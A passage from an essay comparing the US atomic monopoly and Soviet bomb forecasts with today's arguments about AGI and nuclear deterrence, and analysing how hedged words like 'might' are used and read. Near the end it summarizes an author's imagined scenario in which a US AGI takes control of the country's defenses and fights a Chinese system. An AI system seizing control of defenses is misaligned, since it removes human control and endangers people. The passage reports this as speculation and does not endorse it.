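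The scientists also had some luck. Burr says espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, the test would have come in 1950 or 1951, and Franck and his colleagues would have been a year or two too early. The CIA's earliest date would look reasonable, but its best guess of mid-1953 would still have been poor.

The July 1949 estimate was meant to be cautious. According to a State Department cover note, these estimates assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly because they were used by military planners, who put "a premium on being safe". After the Soviet test, the CIA concluded that a Soviet reactor must have been making plutonium since about October 1948, nine months before the estimate.

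Giving two dates also made the error easier to excuse. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written that October, compared the test only with mid-1950, the analysts' earliest date. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the agency's director, told a congressional committee that they had been wrong by "a few months". But the committee's chairman had the forecast in front of him and read out the most probable date, mid-1953, and a senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". The senators could challenge Hillenkoetter because his analysts had written down a year, whereas Mitre gave no year when he told later senators what AGI "might" enable.

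### Hopes for atomic leverage

Several officials expected the monopoly to give the United States more than extra time. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) wrote that if the United States kept its lead, its future would be "much safer" and the chances of preserving peace "greatly increased". He believed the bomb would bring a long-term diplomatic advantage as well as a military one. James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state, wanted to use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable.

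Bush warned of nearly the opposite, that if Washington and London tried to keep the bomb to themselves and control the peace of the world, the Soviets might make extraordinary efforts to build their own, which could eventually lead to a catastrophic war. The Soviets did make such efforts, though Stalin might have ordered them whatever Washington and London did. The war has not happened.

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, moved from one view toward the other. In April 1945, he told Truman in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that no other nation could match the American position for some years, but that it was "practically certain" the United States could not keep it indefinitely. In July he suggested considering how the monopoly could be used to change the character of the Soviet state, which he saw as the main obstacle to international control of the bomb. By September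 11 he had given up on that idea, as he explained in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945). The bomb had by then proved its power by destroying two cities, but he doubted that it could make another government treat its citizens differently.

Even people who had worked on the bomb from the start were unsure what to do with it. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, from November 1945, Bush and Groves "tentatively" answered the question "what do we do with our bombs in the meantime", assuming that talks on international control were under way.

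### Seventy cities and no surrender

The most drastic use of a monopoly is preventive war, in which a state attacks before its rival has the weapon. The United States did not try this, but in 1949 its officers studied what an atomic offensive could achieve if the Soviets started a war. Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon led a committee with two members each from the Army, Navy and Air Force. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet urban areas, mainly with atomic bombs, in about 30 days.

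Harmon and colleagues generously assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target, and left it to another study to judge whether the bombers could get through. They also assumed that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. On these assumptions, they estimated that the offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though the Soviets could repair some of the damage. They put the toll at as many as 2.7 million dead, roughly one in ten of the about 28 million people in the target cities, and another 4 million injured.

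The committee expected that the bombing would not "per se, bring about capitulation" or critically weaken the Soviet leaders' hold on their people. It expected most Soviet citizens to become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, although it would gradually weaken as fuel ran short.

Harmon and his fellow officers still thought the bomb was indispensable, even though they did not expect it to be decisive on its own. They called it the only way to do serious damage quickly to the Soviet war effort, considered the advantages of using it early "transcending", and wanted the means to deliver as many bombs as possible. This combination of views is rare in much of the argument about AGI.

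Their report is a forecast too, and nobody ever tested it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, generally accepted the conclusions but said psychological reactions were "not susceptible to a firm evaluation". They also expected the Soviet oil industry to suffer much more than the average figure suggested. The estimate of industrial damage rests on maps and known bomb effects, so it deserves more trust than the prediction that the Soviets would not surrender, which came from interviews and studies of the Russian character. If many bombers had failed to arrive, the damage would have been smaller and surrender even less likely.

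### What the United States got from it

The atomic monopoly did not make the Soviet Union more manageable for Truman. When he told Stalin at the Potsdam Conference in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin, who already knew about it from his spies, said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. Despite the American monopoly, over the next four years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and Mao Zedong's communists were winning the civil war in China. All three developments shocked Truman, according to *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

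The Soviet army did not invade Western Europe, though Harmon's committee thought it could advance there even under atomic attack. The American monopoly may have deterred an invasion, but Stalin may never have intended one. CIA analysts judged throughout the period that Moscow was unlikely to attack the West, and Steury, writing in the agency's own journal, says later research has supported their judgment.

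The best evidence that the American monopoly restrained Stalin comes from the year after it ended. Burr writes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade the South. The invasion came in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. But Mao had won in China between the test and the invasion, and Burr quotes a historian who says Stalin had grown more confident of the strength of the whole communist bloc. The bomb was probably one of several reasons for Stalin's support. If so, the monopoly had discouraged at least one war, which was a real benefit but far short of dominance.

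This history supports Winter-Levy's point that states don't always use the power they have. It also shows that someone can judge a technology's pace well but its political effects badly. Franck and his colleagues predicted the timing of the Soviet bomb to within a month. But they also feared that once other countries had atomic bombs, one of them might find the temptation to attack American cities without warning "overwhelming", and they recommended studying how to disperse the country's industry and population. No such attack has happened. They also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima, although historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed.

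By contrast, the CIA's nuclear analysts were wrong by nearly four years about when the Soviets would have a bomb, while the agency was right that the Soviets were unlikely to attack. Likewise, a good record of predicting when AI advances will happen is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict what governments will do.

### Why AI might turn out differently

Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner could object that the American monopoly was too weak and too brief to be a good test. Bombs were scarce at first, and Franck and his colleagues expected it to take five or six years to build up "a really substantial stockpile". On that schedule, the Soviets tested their own bomb before the American arsenal was large enough to show what a monopoly could do. If the monopoly had lasted the twenty years Groves predicted, he might also have been right about the diplomatic advantage. The objection is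 fair, because the value of a lead depends partly on how long it lasts.

A second objection is that owning atomic bombs did not make American physicists better at inventing the next weapon. AI might do that for its owner, and the gap could then widen while a rival was trying to close it. This is the most important difference between the two cases, and the events of the 1940s cannot show how much it matters. But the Soviets had two advantages that an AI rival might share. They stole some of the work, and they knew for certain that a bomb could be built. Steury calls that knowledge an "incalculable advantage".

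The comparison also somewhat understates the skeptics' case, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons until 1949. During its monopoly, the United States never had to find a submarine or stop a retaliatory missile, yet it still could not get its way in Berlin by threatening to use the bomb. Today's rivals already have nuclear arsenals. However, the Soviet Union was not defenseless before 1949, because its army could overrun American allies.

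This is one case, with one pair of countries and an American president who chose not to attack. Another president might have chosen differently, and the history of the monopoly would then support a very different lesson. The case does rule out the simplest version of the confident argument, that a state with sole possession of a revolutionary weapon will necessarily dominate its rivals, but it doesn't show how often such a state would succeed if it tried.

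## Why the two groups write differently: norms, money and expertise

In 1948 the CIA's analysts predicted the year of the first Soviet bomb, and a congressional committee later held them accountable for the prediction. RAND's writers on AGI rarely make predictions that can be checked this way, while several AI forecasters readily do. Disagreement about submarines and missile defense doesn't fully explain this difference, because two people who agree on those subjects can still choose between writing "will", "might" and "5 percent".

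Defense researchers may have learned to write cautiously from the institutions that train and review them. If so, wording should depend more on who publishes a piece than on who writes it. Or authors on both sides may write what suits the people who pay them, in which case they should be most confident about the claims that bring in money. A third possibility is that each group knows too little about the other's subject. Nuclear specialists should then misjudge AI about as badly as AI specialists misjudge nuclear weapons.

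### Sherman Kent and the proper use of "might"

American intelligence officers argued about how to word estimates long before anyone wrote about AGI. In March 1951 the CIA's estimators called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) recounts that a State Department official then asked what odds they had in mind. Sherman Kent, one of the estimators, said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

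Kent and a colleague responded with a table of five terms. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75, give or take about 12. The terms below an even chance were "probably not", at about 30 percent, and "almost certainly not", at about 7.

They gave "possible" no number because it covers everything between certainty and impossibility. Kent wanted writers to reserve it for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. Writers were not supposed to strengthen it with "serious" or "distinct". He accepted "might", "may" and "could" as substitutes.

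By that standard, Mitre chose the right word, since he wrote "might" with no modifier and asked the senators to plan. But Kent also warned that using "possible" too often dulls the reader, and "might" introduces four of Mitre's five problems.

Kent also noticed that if an analyst sees a 30 percent chance of something grave and calls it "improbable", as the table requires, readers will take it less seriously than they should. This may tempt think tanks to write "might" instead. Someone at RAND who put the chance of a wonder weapon at 30 percent could reasonably worry that the word "unlikely" would lead readers to dismiss the risk. "Might" keeps their attention, though writing "30 percent" would too.

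Kent was harsher about estimates that are difficult but not impossible, where he thought analysts often looked for a phrase that "absolves us completely of the responsibility". Readers can't tell from the word "might" alone whether a writer is being honest or evasive. A "might" about the arrival of AGI could be evasive, since hundreds of people have given dates and probabilities when asked. The word is easier to defend when the question is whether a nuclear power could be disarmed, because hardly anyone on either side has offered a number.

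Kent's colleagues resisted his efforts to quantify judgments. He called them "poets", but admitted they had one good argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. A later introduction to the essay says his efforts "did not prevail".

### Reform after Iraq, and review at RAND

The mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons revived the argument over how analysts should express probability. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes the estimate's key sentences, which begin "we assess that" and "we judge that". Readers can tell from such verbs that the analysts think something is probably true, but they learn very little about how probable it is. The reforms that followed produced the seven-step scale in Directive 203.

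Even intelligence agencies haven't always used the scale. Their 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the American election included a guide to fourteen probability terms in seven groups, but the key judgments used none of them and gave levels of confidence instead. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in one judgment about Russia's motives, while the National Security Agency had only "moderate confidence".

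These reforms are a poor explanation for RAND's use of "might", because the word isn't on the scale. Writers who had taken their habits from the reforms would write "unlikely" or "very unlikely" and mean a stated range. RAND's use of "might" is much closer to Kent's rule for matters whose odds nobody can estimate.

The volume by Kreps and colleagues describes RAND's "robust and exacting quality-assurance process" for research publications, along with the staff training, project screening and mandatory disclosure it uses to avoid conflicts of interest. It would be natural for reviewers to strike out a "will" that an author couldn't support. But rigor doesn't require vagueness, since a strict reviewer could just as well insist on a probability.

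Two documents allow a rough check of whether review makes RAND's wording more cautious. According to a footnote, Mitre's testimony is "not a research publication", so it didn't have to pass the same review. Mitre hedged anyway, perhaps because he drew the testimony from a RAND paper. The RAND volume contains some of the firmest sentences RAND has published on AGI, and its editors tidied the spelling and style but otherwise left the papers "presented as submitted". This is what one would expect if review normally removes such sentences, but the firmest authors, Fearon and Brundage, were also outsiders, who may simply write that way. The effect of review on RAND's wording will remain conjecture until someone compares drafts from before and after review.

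### What readers hear

There is much better evidence about how readers interpret these words. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports the CIA survey in which analysts most often read "may" as 50 percent. In it, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon gave each of 41 expressions a figure from 0 to 100, in steps of ten. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70 percent of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one.

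| Expression | An example from the AGI debate | Analysts' most common figure | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | Aschenbrenner on dominance | 100% | 91% |
| Seems likely | Aschenbrenner on nuclear deterrents | 70% | 80% |
| May | Negele and colleagues on how near AGI is | 50% | 73% |
| Might | Mitre on a wonder weapon | 50% | 66% |
| Could | Pavel and colleagues on reshaping the global order | 50% | 60% |

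Most analysts agreed on what "likely" means, with 83 percent placing it within 10 points of 70 percent. Readers therefore understand Aschenbrenner's forecasts more or less as he meant them, whether or not he is right. The analysts agreed less about "might", which a third of them placed more than 10 points from the most common reading, and the policy officers agreed even less. The policy officers also tended to assign lower odds to the same words. For example, they most often read "highly likely" as 80 percent, while the analysts most often read it as 90 percent.

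Wark ran the survey informally and worried about collusion within offices, but later research supports his main finding. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that a synthesis of 20 studies covering 52 expressions found broad agreement on most of them. The exception was "possible", which some readers took to mean nearly zero and others nearly 50 percent. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) gives a range of 17 to 89 percent for the same word, with an average of 42. The two accounts differ at the low end, where one gives nearly zero and the other 17 percent. If readers fall into two camps, an average of 42 percent describes few of them.

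People also interpret the same phrase differently depending on context. Experiments reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* found that, with the base rate held constant, people inferred higher odds from the same words when the consequences were worse. A senator might therefore infer higher odds from "might enable a decisive wonder weapon" than Mitre intended. But people also infer lower odds when an event is rare, and nothing like a wonder weapon made by AGI has ever existed, so the two effects would work in opposite directions.

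Training in statistics apparently doesn't make people agree more on what probability phrases mean. Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, asked 881 Dutch speakers to put numbers on 29 phrases that described ordinary situations. Their answers varied widely, and statisticians disagreed with one another about as much as everyone else did.

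A misreading of this kind affected a military decision in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30 percent, but they wrote in their report to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought people would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought the odds were favorable, and the Bay of Pigs invasion went ahead. If the report had included the number, Kennedy would have known what his advisers believed, though he might still have approved the invasion.

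### The price of rounding

Friedman and colleagues tested a possible defense of writing "might", that world politics is too uncertain for numbers to mean anything. They used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each percentage to the middle of the range that a verbal expression covers, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

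| Form of expression | Steps | Average loss of accuracy, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official probability terms | 7 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 11.8% | 236% |
| "We assess", "we judge" | 2 | 31.4% | 562% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding because their forecasts contained the most information. Suppose someone says 3 percent for events that happen 3 percent of the time. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.029. A scale with only two steps rounds the forecast to 25 percent, the middle of the lower half, and the expected score rises to 0.078. The official scale leaves it at 3 percent, the middle of the lowest band, so no accuracy is lost.

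"Might" is less precise than any term in the table. Even "we judge" means a probability above 50 percent, while "might" allows anything between zero and 100. Rounding it the same way turns every forecast into 50 percent. RAND could therefore keep using words instead of numbers and lose very little, as long as it used the official terms.

This result is limited evidence about AGI forecasts. The average forecast looked only 76 days ahead, the sponsors chose questions that could be scored, and forecasters were not randomly assigned to write in words. A forecast about submarines in 2040 may contain far less information, so stating it vaguely would lose less. The study shows that "politics is too complex for numbers" is a bad general rule, but it can't show how much anyone knows about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

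### Are defense people cautious at all?

The largest study of confidence among defense officials found that they were overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analyzed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials, most of them students at colleges for senior officers in Canada, Europe and the United States. When they thought a statement was 90 percent likely to be true, it was true 58 percent of the time. Ninety-six percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about everything. These results contradict some scholars, who argue that defense culture, long seen as cautious, makes officials underconfident by discouraging them from taking analytic risks.

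Friedman's officials were about as overconfident as ordinary people who took the same survey online, and more overconfident than the volunteers in the forecasting tournament. They were also especially prone to false positives, too readily judging statements to be true. Friedman suggests that this may help explain why governments inflate threats and expect more change than occurs. Officials' instincts should therefore, if anything, make them too quick to believe that AGI will overturn the military balance.

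The officials in Friedman's survey were giving quick answers, though, and institutions may correct such answers. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined the second-largest set of judgments, 1,514 forecasts produced by the Middle East division of Canada's intelligence secretariat, and found them underconfident. Perhaps officials are overconfident as individuals and their organizations make them cautious when they publish, which would fit RAND well. But the Canadian analysts weren't the officials Friedman surveyed, and an analysis of 199 American intelligence judgments on nuclear proliferation found considerable overconfidence at first and improvement later. These studies provide the most direct evidence for the norms explanation, but none of that evidence comes from think tanks.

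Wording can also change what leaders do. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information first, contrary to the common fear that numbers encourage recklessness by making shaky judgments look solid. If the same holds for AGI, a think tank that wants to discourage a race has a good reason to replace "might" with a number.

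Using numbers made respondents more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially if they were poorer forecasters. The effect may be small, because Friedman's later and larger data set shows similar biases whether estimates are expressed in words or numbers.

In the AGI debate, it is still conjecture that confident advisers win more trust, which would give AI leaders a reason to write "will". The experiments with numbers don't test this common suspicion, because an adviser can be precise without being confident, for example by giving an event "a 10 percent chance". Kent's account of his customers doesn't support it either. The officials he describes threatened to take an unanswerable question to people who knew far less, but they said they didn't expect the analysts to be very confident. They wanted an estimate they could use for planning.

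### Who pays for the caution

RAND does a great deal of work for government clients, but the claim that it writes what the Pentagon wants to hear can't be tested, because the Pentagon might want to hear either answer. A prediction of dominance could justify a large new program, and doubts about dominance could protect the submarines and missiles the Pentagon already has.

A better version of this explanation is that RAND hedges because a failed prediction would embarrass it in front of the clients it depends on. If so, RAND should be bolder when no client has commissioned the work. Its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative is a fair test, because RAND started it independently and pays for it with "income from operations" and philanthropic gifts, according to the funding statement in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. The named donors and advisers include Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI risk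 work, the foundation Good Ventures, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and longtime supporter of AI safety research. The others are Founders Pledge, Longview, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and a Swedish foundation.

The initiative's papers use "might" and "could" as heavily as anything RAND publishes on AI, even though no government client commissioned them. This counts against the idea that clients dictate the wording, but it doesn't rule out government influence. The statement doesn't break down "income from operations", some of which may come from government contracts, and the same researchers may want to work for the Pentagon next year.

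Donors could also influence RAND's findings. Several have spent years funding research on the dangers of very powerful AI, so if they controlled the findings, one would expect RAND to describe AGI as overwhelming. But the initiative commissioned a chapter by Fearon, who argues that AGI won't undo nuclear deterrence. That is consistent with RAND's statement that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations.

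Donors can shape a field even if they leave researchers free to reach any conclusion, because their money helps decide which questions researchers study. RAND's AGI papers deal at length with loss of control, racing and stability, which these donors care about. Other donors might have paid for many papers on how to hit mobile missile launchers. The disclosure is direct evidence of who pays, but any effect on what RAND writes is an inference.

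### Investors and submarines

AI laboratories have a financial interest in sounding confident. They need enormous amounts of capital, and investors will supply it only if they expect AI to become very valuable. If this interest shapes what laboratory leaders say, they should be most confident that powerful AI will arrive and be worth a lot. They have little financial reason to sound confident that AI could prevent nuclear retaliation, because investors can profit from AI that can't find an enemy's missile submarines.

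In his essays, Amodei is much surer that powerful AI will arrive soon than he is about what it would do to the nuclear deterrent. This pattern fits a financial motive, but it would be equally consistent with his giving an honest opinion about a technology he works on every day and a military problem he doesn't. The OpenAI paper by Pruet and colleagues doesn't read like a pitch to investors, since it does not forecast timelines.

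Advice that goes against an author's own interest would be better evidence of sincerity, but it is hard to tell whether Amodei's does. Blocking chip sales to China hurts Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so it serves the company as well as American security. Slowing the whole industry would reduce Anthropic's growth, but it might also help the leading companies stay ahead.

The evidence that competition affects what AI companies do is more direct. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Brundage notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do so. He adds that companies sometimes used to hold a new model back for many months, but now give outside testers a few days or weeks with it. He accepts that better testing methods may explain part of the change. If competition can shorten safety tests, it could presumably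 also bias forecasts, but no comparable evidence shows that it has.

Aschenbrenner has a more personal stake. When he published *Situational Awareness*, he had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Such a firm benefits when investors value AI companies and their suppliers more highly, and a widely read essay could bring in clients. If money explained his confidence, he should be most confident about dates and spending. He did write boldly about spending, and events have since supported him. But he put a question mark after 2027 and used some of his firmest language about military dominance.

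The founder's financial interest could plausibly explain his military argument, because a government race to AGI would put money into chips and power plants and so help his firm indirectly. It is just as plausible that he started the firm because he already believed what he wrote. As an investor, he has a strong reason to be right about the demand for AI, since he loses money if he is wrong. He has no such reason to be right about whether sensors can find a Russian submarine, and his stake makes him neither more nor less believable on that question.

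### Does unfamiliarity run both ways?

Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI experts are best placed to understand the new technologies but aren't experts on nuclear deterrence, while nuclear specialists don't necessarily keep up with AI breakthroughs. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, had the impression that experts in the two fields weren't talking to each other at all. Lalwani wanted governments to include both AI and nuclear experts when making policy. None of the three offered data to support their views, though they may be right.

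Aschenbrenner leaves out the decoys and sealed letters that trouble nuclear specialists, and Amodei leaves out the drone factories. These omissions are some evidence that writers on the AI side know more about what AI can do than about what an armed force has to do.

The most useful evidence about nuclear specialists comes from RAND's 2017 workshops, where a group made up mostly of nuclear experts had more faith in AI's ability to find hidden missiles than a group that included a prominent AI researcher. Both examples suggest that people overlook the practical difficulties of fields they don't work in. But the workshop evidence is a difference between two discussion groups nine years ago, and the AI researcher was describing much weaker systems than today's.

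Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't seem to make security practitioners expect AGI later. Those the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed gave an earlier median date for AGI than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts did, though the two surveys differed in definition and sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts include many computer scientists, and their median forecast still appears to lag behind recent progress, so falling behind the frontier isn't unique to nuclear specialists.

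Academic training doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap, because people from the same discipline also disagree. Kreps and Fearon are both political scientists, and their chapters appear in the same RAND volume. Kreps thinks AGI could simulate crises, trace the effects of sanctions or a blockade, and show leaders how a rival is likely to interpret a move. She also argues that reaching AGI quickly might be safer than a long period in which nobody knows what anyone else has. Fearon, by contrast, thinks no AI could predict the outbreak of a war two years in advance.

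### Two authors in the wrong place

RAND published one of the boldest AI forecasts in the debate, written by Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do "almost every economically valuable task" that people can do on a computer, more cheaply and more effectively, unless someone seriously tries to prevent it. He takes no position on robots, and allows that people may still do some of this work for reasons other than price or effectiveness. He also expected AI to be superhuman at almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. That was too early, since the best models METR had measured by then failed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person four or five hours.

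Authors who publish with RAND evidently don't have to hedge. A laboratory salary can't explain the forecast either, because Brundage had left OpenAI, although former employees may keep their shares and still see things as the company does. His expertise is a better explanation. He gives dates for AI, but on nuclear weapons he describes what a government might do "if" it believed that a rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent, without ever saying that AI will neutralize it.

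The editors' introduction to the volume by Kreps and colleagues softens his forecast slightly, changing "almost every" task to "most" and dropping the claim that computers will be cheaper and better. It also strengthens Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike into "insurmountable obstacles". If RAND simply preferred caution, the editors should have softened both claims. Editors who work on international security may find it easier to be firm about nuclear weapons than about AI. Or they may just have been shortening two long arguments, and a couple of sentences is too little evidence to tell.

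Zweibelson is the opposite case. He predicted "immediate and total disruption" in a Marine Corps publication, and his publisher's traditions did not restrain him. As far as the article shows, he had no AI company to finance.

Zweibelson's case also shows a weakness in the expertise explanation, which has two versions. One is that knowledge makes authors confident, which fits Brundage on AI and Fearon on deterrence. The other is that authors are confident because they don't know enough to see the difficulties, which fits Aschenbrenner on submarines. Zweibelson writes mainly about military theory, so his certainty about AI fits only the second. He may not have been following the field closely, since in February 2026 he credited the record on a well-known AI exam to Grok 4, which xAI had released the previous July, though slow publication could also explain that. An advocate who can use either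 version can explain almost any author, so it matters which one they choose beforehand.

An author's sources may influence how he writes as much as his employer does. Zweibelson relies on Bostrom, Aschenbrenner, and the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone. He takes the comparison between AGI and the step from atomic to thermonuclear bombs from Aschenbrenner. Mitre cites a history of military innovation to support his point that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. Each sounds rather like his sources, but this is only a correlation in two authors, and people tend to read writers they already agree with.

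Zweibelson writes boldly, but he doesn't claim that the first state with AGI will dominate. His article opens with an imagined future in which the United States reaches AGI in late 2026 and China follows in 2027, partly by theft. In 2030 the American system takes control of the country's defenses. The Chinese system responds within 12 hours, the two systems destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology, and neither country is sure who won.
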